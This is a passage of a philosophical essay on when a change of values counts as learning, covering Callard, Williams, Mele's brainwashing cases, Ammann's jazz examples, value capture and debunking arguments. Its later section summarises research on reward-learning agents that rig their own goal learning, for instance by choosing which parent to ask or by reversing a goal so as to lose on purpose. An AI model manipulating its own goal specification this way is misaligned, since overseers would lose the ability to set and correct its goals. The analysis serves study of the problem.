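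Callard's best reply to Katsafanas and Wolfson is that they have explained why Jane goes to the class, but not what would count as her succeeding. A person who runs to clear his head succeeds if his head clears. But Jane's initial idea of what is good about music may be badly mistaken. Suppose she expects a symphony to tell a story, and discovers after a year that the best ones don't. Judged by the desire she started with, the class failed. Callard can say that it succeeded, because we should judge Jane's first ideas about music by the understanding she was working towards.

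The reply works against any attempt to explain Jane by a fixed wish, but not against Wolfson's student, who is curious about what is good in the music, whatever that turns out to be. She already has this ordinary desire, and what satisfies it depends on the music rather than on her first idea of it. It also seems better to take the standard from the music than from the later self. Graduates of the school programme also look back and approve of how they changed, but that does not show that they have understood the forest.

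Callard avoids this problem because she holds that people can aspire only to what is really good. Thomason notes that, on this view, nobody can aspire to be a gangster, since being a gangster has no value of its own to grasp. Thomason suspects that this leaves too little room for unusual goods, and gives the example of the singer Lemmy Kilmister, who wanted Motörhead to be the dirtiest rock band in the world. Also, if people can aspire only to good things, we must know that the forest is worth revering before we can say that the joiner aspired to revere it, so we can't use his aspiration as evidence of its worth. The difference between acquiring a value to serve an old one and acquiring it for the sake of the new thing still holds despite these criticisms, but I think it is less clear that we need proleptic reasons to explain it.

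### Williams and McDowell

Callard also disagrees with Bernard Williams's influential account of what it is to have a reason. In *Internal and external reasons*, Williams argued that a person has a reason to do something only if sound deliberation could lead him to it from the motives he already has. He counted loyalties, projects and patterns of emotional reaction as motives, as well as desires. Deliberation could include finding means to an end, fitting two aims together, or imagining an outcome in so much detail that one stops wanting it or wants something new. It also has to correct mistakes, so a man who wants a gin and tonic and believes that the petrol in front of him is gin has no reason to drink it.

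Williams took his main example from a Henry James story. Owen Wingrave's family want him to join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers, but Owen hates everything about military life. His family may insist that he has a reason to join, whatever he happens to want. Williams calls this an external reason, and argues that nobody has such reasons:

1. If something is a reason for Owen to join, it must be possible for him to join for that reason.
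2. Owen has no motive to join, so he could act on the reason only by coming to believe in it and thereby acquiring a new motive.
3. He must come to believe in it because he is considering the matter rightly. It wouldn't be enough for his family to win him over with moving rhetoric.
4. To consider the matter rightly is to deliberate correctly.
5. Deliberation has to start from the motives he already has. If it could lead him to join, he had an internal reason all along, and if it couldn't, it won't give him the new motive.
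6. So there are no external reasons.

On this argument, the joiner can have a reason to go on the walks, because he is curious. But it seems he can't have a reason to revere the forest until his curiosity has brought him to a point from which he could reach reverence by deliberating. Callard thinks aspirants have reasons beyond that limit. She compares Anne and Sue, who enjoy music slightly and equally. Sue is content with this and Anne wants to appreciate music more, so only Anne has a reason to take the class. Callard argues that no amount of imagination would take Anne from her faint enjoyment to the full value of music, so Williams can't account for her reason. Wolfson answers that Anne is dissatisfied or curious and Sue isn't, and that Williams would count this among Anne's motives. That seems right about her reason to take the class, but it leaves open whether the worth of music already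 gives her a reason to love it.

In *Might there be external reasons?*, John McDowell rejected the fourth step of Williams's argument. He agreed that Owen would have to come to consider the matter rightly, but denied that correct deliberation is the only way to do so. He drew on Aristotle's idea that a good upbringing gives people a way of seeing what situations call for. A child who has learned kindness sees a crying classmate as someone to comfort, though nobody ever proved to her, from what she already wanted, that she should. An adult who missed such an upbringing might need something like a conversion to gain this way of seeing. The conversion wouldn't have to be a rational step by the standards he had beforehand, as long as he saw the matter correctly afterwards.

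Williams replied that what a person has reason to do depends partly on his own failings. A man prone to temptation, for example, has good reason to take precautions that a perfectly wise man doesn't need. Likewise, Jane has reason to bribe herself with chocolate to get through a symphony, though an ideal listener doesn't, so we can't work out all her reasons by asking what someone who saw the value of music perfectly would do. But this doesn't refute the claim that a person can come to see something's worth without being argued into it.

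Williams comes close to accepting that claim, since he thinks there is no sharp line between rational thought and conversion. Brunero's *Recent Work on Internal and External Reasons* examines several later arguments for Williams's conclusion and finds none sufficient. Those who accept that conclusion can still agree that a person may acquire a value without argument. They will only deny that she had a reason to hold it before anything in her could lead her to it.

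McDowell's account is less helpful in separating learning from luck. If the forest merits reverence, the pupils in the school programme see it correctly, but so would a man converted in an afternoon by a stirring speech. McDowell needed to show only that seeing something rightly doesn't require a particular kind of reasoning. For someone to have *learned* to see it rightly, what is good about the thing must also have played some part in how she came to see it that way.

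### Learning from experience

Experience is the obvious way for that to happen. Wolfson cites the classicist Myles Burnyeat, who wrote in a 1980 essay on Aristotle that practice "has cognitive powers". You can learn from other people that skiing is enjoyable, but Burnyeat says that in a stronger sense you learn it only by trying skiing and coming to enjoy it. Someone who has done so knows something that a person who has only heard about skiing doesn't, and she learned it through experience, not argument.

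In ordinary induction, we draw general conclusions about the world from particular observations. Elijah Millgram's *Practical Induction* (1997) argues that we also draw general conclusions about what matters from particular experiences of things going well or badly. For example, a woman goes to a string quartet expecting to be bored, finds it absorbing, and concludes that quartets are worth her time. Her pleasure is more like an observation, a sign that what she was doing was worthwhile, than the goal she was pursuing.

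Millgram used this to argue against the view that practical reasoning is only finding means to ends we already have. People often face situations their existing desires have not prepared them for. Someone who could reason only about means would keep pursuing the same ends in the new situation, and could not find out that they had become pointless or that something better was available. He would be like a person who could draw conclusions from his beliefs but could not check them by observation.

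An induction can go wrong. The joiner might enjoy ten walks in a row because the botanist tells good stories, and conclude that he loves the forest. If he then goes alone in the rain and is bored, he should doubt that conclusion. He has better grounds for it if he begins to notice for himself which oaks carry the rare lichens, and is as interested in November as he was in May.

This also explains how the deep joy that only people who love the forest find there can count in the forest's favour. The joy is a benefit, which gives people a reason to want to love the forest, but it is also evidence of the forest's worth, though a better explanation of the joy could defeat that evidence.

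But it may be evidence only of how well the forest and a particular person suit each other. Callard describes her career as a classicist as "brief and doomed", and she doesn't conclude that Classics is worthless. A person who finds something absorbing has learned that it is worth his time, but not yet that it merits everyone's reverence. The joiner can get some evidence of that by asking whether people unlike him find the same things in the forest and can point them out to him. It will help if some of them disliked the forest at first.

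### When a change counts as learning

These philosophers disagree about what reasons are, but their accounts suggest several conditions that a change of values must meet to count as learning.

- *There is something to get wrong.* Williams's gin drinker is mistaken about what is in the glass, Callard's aspirant may find that there was nothing to aspire to, and Millgram's inductions can fail. If nothing could make reverence for the forest a mistake, nobody could learn to revere it.
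- *What the thing is like helps to explain the change.* This excludes the family's moving rhetoric, which would have worked on Owen whether or not army life had anything to be said for it. It allows for testimony, provided that the botanist's word depends on what she found.
- *The person could have been disappointed.* Wolfson's student may decide after a fair try that music isn't for her, and Williams's deliberator may lose a desire once he imagines its object in detail.
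- *She can now respond to something she used to miss.* Callard felt responsible for texts that had once meant little to her, and Katsafanas found things in running that he hadn't noticed when he began.

Callard would also require the change to be the person's own work. McDowell would not require this, since a child doesn't arrange her own upbringing. Williams holds that a person had a reason to change only if there was a route to the change from her earlier motives. None of them requires an argument, or a pure motive at the start, so Jane can meet all four conditions while eating chocolate.

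The widow doesn't meet these conditions in her first year of singing, but she does by the fifth. Some pupils in the school programme might too. One teacher keeps the class indoors and rehearses the songs until everyone feels what the songs describe. Another takes the children out among the trees with a magnifying glass, and when a girl says she has looked at the lichens and finds them boring, he lets her keep that opinion.

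## Values put in place by conditioning or manipulation

Unlike the widow and the joiner, the pupils who rehearsed songs indoors until they felt what the songs described did not set out to change. Other people decided what they would come to value. Philosophers usually treat such cases as threats to autonomy, or self-government, and ask whether a value someone acquires this way is really her own. Whether she has learned anything is a different question, but the two are easy to confuse because the same interference can mean that the answer to both is no.

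### Ann and Beth

Alfred Mele introduced a much-discussed case in his book *Autonomous Agents* (1995), and Cyr gives a later version in *Why History Matters for Moral Responsibility*. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys almost every minute. Beth, an equally talented colleague, has thought carefully for years about how to live and values many things above philosophy. She is confident that long days in the office would destroy much of what is good in her life. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann. Without telling either woman, he hires psychologists to find out what makes Ann so productive. He then hires brainwashers, who give Beth Ann's ranking of values and remove all her competing values. Beth now stays late at the office to review a manuscript for a journal.

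Ann and Beth have the same values and reason about them equally well. You could not tell from examining their minds today that Beth was brainwashed and Ann was not. Yet Ann's devotion to philosophy seems to be her own, and Beth's does not. Mele argues that whether a value is someone's own therefore depends partly on how she came to have it, not only on what her mind is like now.

Weimer (2009), in *Beyond History*, sets out the condition that Mele drew from such cases. Someone does not hold a value autonomously if

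- she acquired it in a way that bypassed her capacities for controlling her own mental life, such as her ability to assess and revise her values, and
- as a result of the bypassing, she is practically unable to get rid of it, meaning that she can't bring about the conditions in which she could shed it, and they are not going to arise by themselves.

Beth meets both parts, because the brainwashers bypassed her judgement and removed the values that might have led her to object. Mele makes an exception for people who arrange the bypassing themselves. If the widow had taken a pill to make herself revere the forest, her reverence could still be autonomous, although she would have learned nothing about the oaks from it.

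Mele's case of Athena also describes someone who could hold a value autonomously without having learned it. He imagines her coming into existence by magic, with a full set of beliefs, desires and values and a strong ability to shed any of them. Mele (2025) does not claim in *Moral Responsibility* that such a being is possible, but if she is, he sees nothing to stop her from holding her values autonomously from the start. He therefore requires a person's history only to be free of a certain kind of interference. Learning requires more. If Athena begins life revering a forest she has never seen, nobody has tampered with her, but she has not learned to revere it, because nothing about the forest helps to explain why she does.

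Beth has not learned about philosophy at second hand from Ann, even if Ann loves it because of what she has found in it over twenty years. The brainwashers copied Ann, so what she found helps to explain what Beth now feels, much as the botanist's findings help to explain why people who trust her revere the forest. But the dean chose Ann for her long hours, and if she had worked them out of vanity, the brainwashers would have given Beth the vanity. The botanist, by contrast, would have reported a plantation if she had found one.

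### The case against history

Harry Frankfurt wrote that if someone does what he wants to do and is wholeheartedly behind the desire, "it really does not matter how he got that way", provided that the desire fits well enough with the rest of his mind. Frankfurt was writing about moral responsibility, and much of this debate concerns whether Beth deserves credit or blame for what she does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) describes similar theories of self-government, which require only that a person's motives agree with her own point of view, for instance with her desires about which of her desires should move her. On a strict version, an addict who has no objection to her addiction governs herself, however she came to accept it.

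Defenders of this view have to explain why Beth's case is troubling. *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation, and Blame* suggests that such stories involve clear wrongs to the victim and raise puzzles about personal identity. Perhaps readers are responding to the wrong done to Beth, or wondering whether she is still the same person. Mele has a good reply to the first suggestion. A brain tumour could have caused the same sudden change without anyone wronging Beth, and he expects that most readers would reach the same verdict. The puzzle about identity is more serious when someone replaces most of a person's values than when they add one. A woman who wakes up revering a forest, and is otherwise as she was, is surely the same woman.

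Cyr argues that nobody chooses the character she starts with, so the first actions for which a child is responsible come from values that she merely happens to have. If people can be responsible for acting on values that they owe entirely to luck, then Beth can be responsible for acting on hers, which she also owes to luck. Cyr concludes that manipulation reduces responsibility without removing it, because the more a person owes to luck, the less control she has. Similarly, a despicable man who undergoes a sudden religious conversion deserves some credit for his first good deed, but less than someone who had worked to become good.

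This argument makes it hard to distinguish clearly between manipulation and the ordinary luck of birth. It also allows that Beth could make her new values her own by reflecting on them and revising them, as a growing child does. But it doesn't make her enthusiasm on the first evening better evidence about philosophy, since a child born with Ann's values would be no better placed than Beth to tell us whether philosophy deserves twelve hours a day.

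### Asking the person

If history matters, we need some way to tell a good history from a bad one. The obvious test, whether the person herself would have approved of the change beforehand, is too strict. It gives the right answer about Beth, who would have refused, but it would also rule out some of the best changes that people go through.

Two farmers have hated each other since a lawsuit, and each would reject any scheme to make him respect the other. Then a storm shuts them in the same hut for a week, and each learns, without wanting to, that the other is brave and rather funny. This fits Callard's point that nobody acquires a new value just by approving of it.

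Approval in advance is not sufficient either. Mele describes Alice, an addiction specialist who decides after careful reflection to make herself addicted to heroin to experience certain effects directly. Later she judges the experiment too dangerous and finds that she can't get rid of her desire for heroin. She developed the desire autonomously but no longer possesses it autonomously.

Asking whether a person approves of her new values afterwards is too weak a test. Beth now ranks philosophy above everything else, so she will probably be glad of the change, but she will be judging it by the ranking the brainwashers gave her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) makes the general point that manipulation can taint a person's judgements about her desires as thoroughly as the desires themselves, and that asking her to approve of those judgements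 in turn starts an infinite regress. Requiring her attitudes to fit together doesn't help either, because, as John Christman points out in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), conditioning could produce a coherent set of desires, or even a coherent life.

Christman therefore asked about the process as well as the result. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes his three conditions. A person is autonomous with respect to a desire if

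1. she did not resist its development when she attended to it, or would not have resisted if she had attended;
2. her lack of resistance did not come from anything that inhibits self-reflection; and
3. her reflection is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

The first condition is difficult to apply when the process changes the person whose resistance is in question. The farmers as they were before the storm would resist. Christman later revised the test. Weimer reports that he now asks whether a person would feel alienated from an attitude after sustained critical reflection on it in light of the process that produced it.

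Graduates of the school programme could apply this test at forty. They would read the council's minutes, learn that nobody had asked whether the oaks merited reverence, and see whether they still revered them. If one woman did, it would be odd to insist that the council was still governing her. The test is much better than asking whether she is happy with her values, because it makes her consider facts that the council would rather she didn't know.

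Its weakness is that she has to judge those facts with the mind that the process gave her. Christman himself objected to Robert Young's similar theory on the grounds that severe conditioning might leave people identifying with their desires even after they learned the source. Christman's own conditions about reflection should exclude the crudest cases, but Weimer notes that a manipulator need not damage his victim's ability to reflect. He can put the new values at the centre of her identity, so that she judges everything else by them and seldom judges them. The verdict then depends on which values were installed. Beth might think clearly about what the dean did and conclude that it was outrageous but that she is grateful. If the brainwashers had also made her care above all about independence, she might be horrified.

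People can also reject a good value because of its history. A snob discovers that he loves a certain kind of song because a kitchen maid used to sing it, and he is so ashamed that he stops listening. The songs are no worse than they were, and he had learned to hear what was good in them. The widow, by contrast, knows exactly why she joined the ceremonies and is comfortable with it, so she would pass Christman's test as soon as she felt any reverence, even if she had never looked at a lichen.

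### Three people who love jazz

Nora Ammann's account depends on how much control a person has while their values are changing. In each of her three examples, someone comes to love jazz.

Daniel is so bored at a jazz concert with a friend that he secretly sleeps through part of it. But he suspects that jazz has some value he hasn't grasped, so he spends several weeks listening attentively and going to more concerts. He struggles at first but eventually loves jazz as his friend does. Elsa joins a cult that venerates the love of jazz and uses psychological pressure and drugs to instill that love in its members. Finley has no particular attitude to jazz until a recommender system, the software that picks what a video site shows each user, starts showing Finley many videos about the joys of jazz. A few weeks later Finley is obsessed, and goes to concerts and reads books about jazz.

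Ammann calls Daniel's change legitimate and Elsa's illegitimate. She takes the word from political philosophy, where it concerns an institution's procedures, and applies it to how a change came about, whatever the merits of the resulting value. She judges legitimacy by how far the person determines the process and whether they can still slow it, stop it or redirect it. Daniel could have given up on any evening. Elsa may have chosen her first visits freely, but the cult then exploited her psychological make-up until she had little say in what happened. Finley's case is somewhere in between. Nobody coerced Finley, but the company's commercial interests shaped the recommendations, and such platforms can encourage compulsive watching, which makes it harder to step back.

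This criterion explains what went wrong for Beth without requiring people to approve of their future values. It can also accommodate the farmers, who could not leave the hut but remained free to go on despising each other. It is less useful for identifying learning. The widow directed every step of her change and could have stopped at any time, yet in the first year she learned nothing about the forest. Finley had much less control, but could learn a great deal from a video in which a pianist explains what her left hand is doing. The software did not select jazz for its worth, since it would have recommended films about gardening if those had held Finley's attention better, but the pianist may still have taught Finley to hear that worth.

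Ammann allows that legitimacy may come in degrees, and she says that self-determination does not fully account for it. She wants to test the account on parenting and education. In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, she explains that she wants such an account because AI systems increasingly affect how people's values develop. She argues that their makers need to ensure that the systems neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones.

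### Teaching birds to fly

Upbringing is the hardest case for all these criteria. A three-year-old can't approve of her upbringing in advance, and she has few settled values for it to override. If she approves of it at thirty, she will be judging it by standards she learned from it. As a child, she has some power to resist her parents but very little to choose a different upbringing.

In 1963, the philosopher of education R. S. Peters described the difficulty as a paradox of moral education. We want children to become people who act intelligently, for reasons they understand. But in the years when adults can influence them most, children can't yet follow such reasons, so adults have to start by giving them habits, which seems likely to stop them from thinking for themselves. Peters replied that it need not. He compared reason to a palace entered through the courtyard of habit, and said adults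 should take care that the early training doesn't prevent the child from going further.

Some habits would help a child judge the forest later, such as keeping quiet, looking under loose bark, and going back to the same tree in different seasons. A child who feels reverence whenever a certain song begins has also acquired a habit, but it will not help her find out whether the forest deserves reverence.

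Mele's condition is hard to apply to very young children, because nobody can bypass abilities that a child does not yet have. We can look instead at the abilities her upbringing leaves her with. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, theories that stress reasoning support the idea that if a person's education made her unable to question her own attitudes, her "programmers" would in effect govern her. Weimer proposes a related requirement for adults, using the example of Martin Luther, who is supposed to have told the imperial assembly at Worms in 1521 that he could do no other. Luther's convictions could be his own even if he was unable to give them up. But suppose that the evening before, someone had brought him reliable evidence that a rebellious translator had inserted the passages he relied on. If his commitment made him unable to understand this evidence, or to change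 his views in response, we would start to doubt that he controlled his convictions.

The programme's graduates are in a similar position when the historians report that the oaks date from 1880. A graduate who can adjust her reverence to the news, as the widow did, has a good claim to call what is left of it her own. Another may be able to hear the report only as an insult. Both had the same schooling, so the programme alone does not determine what kind of adult a graduate becomes. Cyr quotes Joel Feinberg's remark that a child's role in shaping himself grows continuously and has begun by birth. Callard likewise thinks that parents and teachers usually help with a learner's own activity and can't replace it.

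The adults' aims still matter. Daniel Dennett, in a passage from *Freedom Evolves* (2003) that The Information Philosopher reproduces, points out that educators also design their dealings with us to further their own ends, and asks how we are to distinguish good education from propaganda and brainwashing. C. S. Lewis offered one answer in *The Abolition of Man* (1943). He thought teachers in the past dealt with their pupils as grown birds deal with young ones when teaching them to fly. The new kind of teacher was more like a poultry-keeper, who makes birds one way or another for purposes the birds know nothing about. Lewis's example is the Roman father who told his son that it was sweet and fitting to die for his country. The father was sharing a value he held. Someone who thinks the sentiment is baseless but useful for young men to have can only produce it in them from outside.

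By this standard the council members fit Lewis's description of poultry-keepers, since they wanted reverence for its effects and never asked whether it was warranted. But the description fits only the first generation. Graduates will become teachers who sincerely revere the forest. By the fifth generation, the teachers will be like Lewis's grown birds teaching young ones, but they will be using the same songs and nobody will have checked the oaks. Their sincerity will not make the reverence warranted, just as the Roman father's sincerity did not make it sweet to die for Rome. Lewis would not have relied on sincerity alone, because he held that some things merit certain feelings and that good teaching trains children to have them. So we also need to know whether the teaching depends on what its objects merit. The teacher with the magnifying glass would have had to change his lesson if there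 had been no lichens, whereas the songs could have been taught just as well in a plantation.

### When nobody is steering

A dean set out to change Beth's values and a cult set out to change Elsa's, but values can also deteriorate when no one is trying to change them. C. Thi Nguyen calls one such process value capture in his 2024 paper of that name. A person whose values are rich and subtle, or becoming so, enters a social setting that offers simplified, usually numerical, versions of them, and these come to dominate her practical reasoning. For example, someone takes up exercise for her health and ends up caring about her daily step count, or a scholar who wanted to understand something ends up working for citations.

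Suppose a walkers' club in the forest society prints a booklet listing three hundred notable oaks, with a box to tick beside each, and publishes its members' totals every autumn. The club only wants to help beginners. A member who has loved the forest since childhood takes a booklet, and at first she uses it to find valleys she has never visited. Two years later she hurries past a hollow full of ferns because it has no listed tree, and she is impatient with a friend who wants to stop.

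Nguyen objects that such measures leave things out, because institutions need numbers that mean the same thing everywhere and so tend to omit whatever is particular to one place or person. He also objects that someone who takes over a ready-made measure lets its designer do work that people normally do for themselves, which is to adjust their values as they find out what suits them and their circumstances. The measure is attractive because it is clear, so the walker always knows how she is doing and can compare herself with other members. These are benefits of caring about the total, and they don't make a ticked box any more worth having. Her case is therefore one of motivated value change. Beth's case also needs no manipulator, but it isn't motivated, because her tumour offers her no such benefits.

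She also does well on the other criteria. She chose to take the booklet and could put it away tomorrow. She knows how she came to care about the total, and does not mind. But she has lost some of her ability to notice the forest.

Simple measures can help people learn, though. A beginner who can't yet tell a remarkable oak from an ordinary one needs somewhere to start, and the booklet may help the joiner as chocolate helped Jane, the student who bribed herself to sit through symphonies. We could find out which effect the booklet was having by showing each of them a magnificent tree that the club had missed. The joiner would want to look at it, whereas the captured walker would want to know whether it counted.

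### Kinds of reason and who directs the change

The cases in the table show that a change in values can be made for right-kind or wrong-kind reasons, no matter who directs it. The table omits the convalescent whose fever left her moved by the forest, because no reason of either kind explains her change.

| Who directs the change | Right-kind reason: what the thing is like | Wrong-kind reason: what valuing it brings |
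|---|---|---|
| The person herself | The joiner goes on winter walks to find out what the botanist sees in the forest. | The widow learns the songs to make peace with her neighbours. |
| Someone else | A teacher takes children out with a magnifying glass and lets the lichens interest them, or not. | The council has children rehearse reverence so that there will be fewer feuds. |
| Nobody | The farmers, shut in by a storm, notice each other's courage. | The walker comes to care about her total because a number is clear and easy to compare. |

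We may know a case's row and column and still not know whether anyone has learned anything. Suppose a councillor studies the oaks for years, becomes rightly convinced that they merit reverence, and puts a drug in the wells that makes everyone revere them. His reason is of the right kind and he directs the change, so he belongs in the same cell as the teacher with the magnifying glass. But unlike the teacher, who showed the children the lichens, he never shared his reasons.

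## Would a different reward have produced a different value?

The councillor who drugged the wells had studied the oaks for years, but the citizens who drank the water learned none of what he knew. One way to look for learning is to ask what would have made people value something else. If the council had read that societies which revere an ancient bridge have fewer feuds, it would have commissioned songs about a bridge, and the pupils in the school programme would have grown up revering the bridge instead.

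The switched-reward test is to ask whether someone who came to hold a value because it was rewarded would have come to hold a different one if that had been rewarded instead. The widow would have gone to the bridge if the people who sang there had been the ones making up their quarrels. The lonely clerk would deny that he is like this, but if his friends had come to despise the forest, he would probably have reread the survey and found it even weaker than before. By contrast, a bonus for revering the bridge would not have helped the botanist find rare lichens on it in her first twenty years of study.

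The test relies on the fact that the demon could attach its reward to anything. If people's values follow the reward, then when we find out that somebody values a thing, we learn where the demon put the reward but nothing about the thing itself.

Suppose a foreign visitor thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the forest merits reverence. She meets a citizen who came to revere it by reading the survey, and she believes that the survey convinces 80 per cent of its readers if the forest merits reverence and 20 per cent if it doesn't. By Bayes's rule, she should now put the chance at (0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2), or about 63 per cent. Now suppose instead that the citizen went through the school programme, and that it produces reverence in 90 per cent of pupils whatever the forest is like. The same calculation gives (0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.9), so her estimate should stay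 at 30 per cent.

A value can pass the test even if the people who hold it didn't learn it. The villager whose fever left her moved by the forest had no reward that could have been different. The councillor with the drug was convinced about the oaks, so he would not have used it for the bridge, however much peace the bridge promised. The citizens' reverence therefore depends, through his studies, on what the forest is like, and a visitor who knew the whole story could treat it as evidence, even though the citizens learned nothing themselves.

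### The pill and the library

Philosophers reason in a similar way when they give debunking arguments, which start from how a belief arose and conclude that the person isn't justified in holding it. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, explain the idea with a thought experiment adapted from the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The discovery doesn't show that the belief is false, and one species of baobab grows wild in north-west Australia. But it takes away your reason for confidence, because the pill would have worked just as well if Australia had no baobabs. Epistemologists call such a discovery an undercutting defeater, to distinguish it from evidence that the belief is false, such as a map showing no baobabs in Australia.

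A debunking argument about values has the same two premises:

1. A certain process produced these values.
2. That process does not track which things are really valuable.
3. So the people who hold these values are not justified in holding them.

In the best-known version, the process is natural selection and the reward is having descendants. Darwin wrote in 1871 that if people grew up under the same conditions as hive-bees, unmarried women would think it their sacred duty to kill their brothers. The philosopher Sharon Street argued in 2006 that there is no reason to think knowing the moral truth would have helped our ancestors reproduce. If so, it would be an extraordinary coincidence if selection had given us the right values.

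Most of the dispute concerns the second premise, which needs separate support in each case. Natural selection has probably made us afraid of snakes because snakes are dangerous, so the origin of that fear counts in its favour. The council's reward would track worth in the same way if peace came only to societies that revered worthy things, but nothing suggests that this is so.

The main reply to debunking arguments is that a person can have good present grounds for a value even if its origin was unreliable. After learning about the pill, you can look up baobabs in a library. If a book on the plants of Western Australia lists them, you are justified in your belief again, although the pill is still why you first held it. The widow is in a similar position once she can point to the lichens.

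The reply works only if a person's present grounds are independent of the suspect origin. Suppose the pill also made every book about Australian trees seem to mention baobabs. Checking the library would then be useless, and you might never notice. The clerk's grounds have the same problem, because his wish for company led him to revere the forest and also made the objections to the survey look pedantic.

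This is why the scope of a debunking argument matters. Dale and Saad distinguish local arguments, which target particular values, from global ones, which target all values in some domain, such as morality. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, for example, argue that evolution undermines our confidence in egoism but not in impartial concern for everyone's good. Someone who accepts this can use her remaining values to correct the others. A global argument leaves her nothing to check with, because it casts the same doubt on any moral judgement she relies on. Dale and Saad say global arguments are arguably the least plausible. When an argument would overturn so many of our beliefs, it may be more reasonable to reject the argument. Some critics add that such arguments would debunk many beliefs outside morality too.

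The argument against the school programme gives a graduate reason to doubt only her reverence. If she loses confidence in it, she can still use her honesty, her curiosity and her working knowledge of trees to check whether it is warranted.

### An agent that chooses whom to ask

Someone who relies on her present grounds should also consider how she gathered them. A person can weigh every piece of evidence correctly and still steer the conclusion by choosing which evidence to look for. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) analyzes this mathematically for software agents that learn what their goal is while pursuing it. Its running example is a child who will become either a banker or a doctor. He asks one parent which career to aim at and adopts whatever goal that parent names. Banking is easier, so he will score 10 if his goal is banking and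 1 if it is medicine.

Suppose the child knows that his mother will say "banker" with probability 0.9 and his father with probability 0.2. His expected score is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1 = 9.1 if he asks his mother and 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.8 if he asks his father. A child who wants the highest possible score, by whichever goal he ends up with, will ask his mother, and he will probably "learn" that he ought to be a banker. He takes her answer seriously and would have accepted "doctor" from her, but he steered the result by choosing which parent to ask.

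Now switch the rewards, so that medicine scores 10 and banking 1.

| Whom the child asks | Chance of hearing "banker" | Expected score if banking is easier | Expected score if medicine is easier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother | 0.9 | 9.1 | 1.9 |
| Father | 0.2 | 2.8 | 8.2 |

He will ask his father, and will probably learn that he ought to be a doctor. His parents' opinions are the same as before.

A learning process is *riggable* if the agent's choice of actions can change the goal that it will learn on average. Here the average goal is nine parts banking to one part medicine if he asks his mother, and two parts to eight if he asks his father. A process is *uninfluenceable* if the state of the world fixes the goal, and the agent's actions only help it to find out what that state is. More exactly, there must be a fixed rule that gives the probability P(R | μ) of each goal R in each possible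 world μ. After any history h of actions and observations, the probability of a goal must then be

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h),

where the sum runs over the possible worlds. The history can change how likely each world is, but it has no other effect on the goal. Suppose the parents always agree, and the child thinks it equally likely that both would say "banker" or both "doctor". Then the process is uninfluenceable. He can expect 5.5 whichever parent he asks, so he has nothing to gain by choosing between them.

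Armstrong and colleagues prove that every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Conversely, for any unriggable process there is an uninfluenceable one, perhaps with a larger set of possible worlds, that leads on average to the same goals and therefore to the same best behaviour.

They also show that a process is riggable exactly when the goals can be relabelled so that the agent's best policy is certain to do worse than some other policy by every goal the agent might learn. For example, suppose that asking the mother loses the child 1 point whatever he ends up wanting. He can still expect to score 8.1 by asking her, so he does. But as a banker he then scores 9 when he could have had 10, and as a doctor he scores 0 when he could have had 1.

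However, an agent can steer the process without changing the averages. In another of their examples, a coin decides whether an agent will play white or black at chess, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, the agent can reverse this goal so that it will want the other side to win. Either way, the goal is a win for white half the time, so the process is unriggable. But the agent will reverse the goal, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. Similarly, if an official swapped the survey reports on an ancient forest and a plantation, as many people as before would revere a forest, but they would all revere the wrong one. A visitor who applied the switched-reward test only to the number of reverent people would not notice the swap.

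The researchers also trained simple agents on a small grid, where every step lowered the score by 0.1. One agent knew that the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor". It walked to the mother and back before collecting the banker's money, and scored 9.5. Going straight to the money would have scored 9.9. A second agent knew that both parents would say "doctor", and it asked neither. Without an answer, the learning process treated the two goals as equally likely, so the agent collected the money for an expected score of 4.9. Judged by the doctor goal, which either parent would have given it, its true score was −0.1.

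People do both. The clerk might travel a long way to hear a lecturer who he knows will praise the forest. If he suspects what the historians will say about the oaks, he can stay home on the night of their talk and never have to dismiss an argument.

Armstrong and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to pursue whatever goal someone writes in an envelope an hour from now. The agent can write the goal itself. Their remedy is to have it pursue the goal that someone *would have* written if nobody had turned the agent on. It can still write its own message, but it won't learn from that what the envelope would have contained. The widow could similarly ask what she would have made of the forest if she had never quarrelled with anyone. She can't know, but she can ask people who have no quarrels to read the same reports and walk the same paths.

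An uninfluenceable process can still be a poor guide to worth, because the envelope might have contained nonsense. Once the council has chosen the songs, a seven-year-old can do little to steer what she will come to revere, so for her the process is close to uninfluenceable, but it still installs a value. Only the council can rig it. Armstrong and colleagues also observe that a process people can modify while it is running will almost certainly be riggable, so making an agent impossible to steer also makes it impossible to correct.

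### Giving people opposite incentives

We can't see what the same person would have come to value under a different reward, so applying the switched-reward test to a person usually involves guessing. Experimenters can do better by randomly assigning similar people to opposite incentives and comparing what they come to think.

Judgements of fairness are a natural place to look because people care about both fairness and money. In the experiments in *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992), people bargained with an opponent, and failing to settle led to a strike that was costly for both. The negotiators' ideas of a fair outcome tended to favour their own side.

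In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Linda Babcock and colleagues investigated how this comes about. They began by asking why the two sides in a lawsuit often fail to settle, even though going to court is expensive and risky. One study of asbestos suits found that only 37 cents of every dollar the two sides spent ended up with the plaintiffs.

The volunteers read the file of a real case in which a motorcyclist, injured in a collision with a car, was suing the driver for $100,000. In each pair, one person was randomly assigned to play the plaintiff and the other the defendant. Before they bargained, they guessed what a judge would award, with a bonus for accuracy, and wrote down what they considered a fair settlement. In 47 pairs the volunteers learned their roles before reading the file, and in another 47 they learned them only after reading it.

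When people learned their roles before reading the case, the plaintiffs' guesses of the judge's award were on average about $18,500 higher than the defendants', and 28 per cent of the pairs failed to settle. When they learned their roles after reading, the gap was about $7,000 and 6 per cent failed to settle. Both groups had the same interest in thinking well of their own side, so most of the bias must have arisen during the reading.

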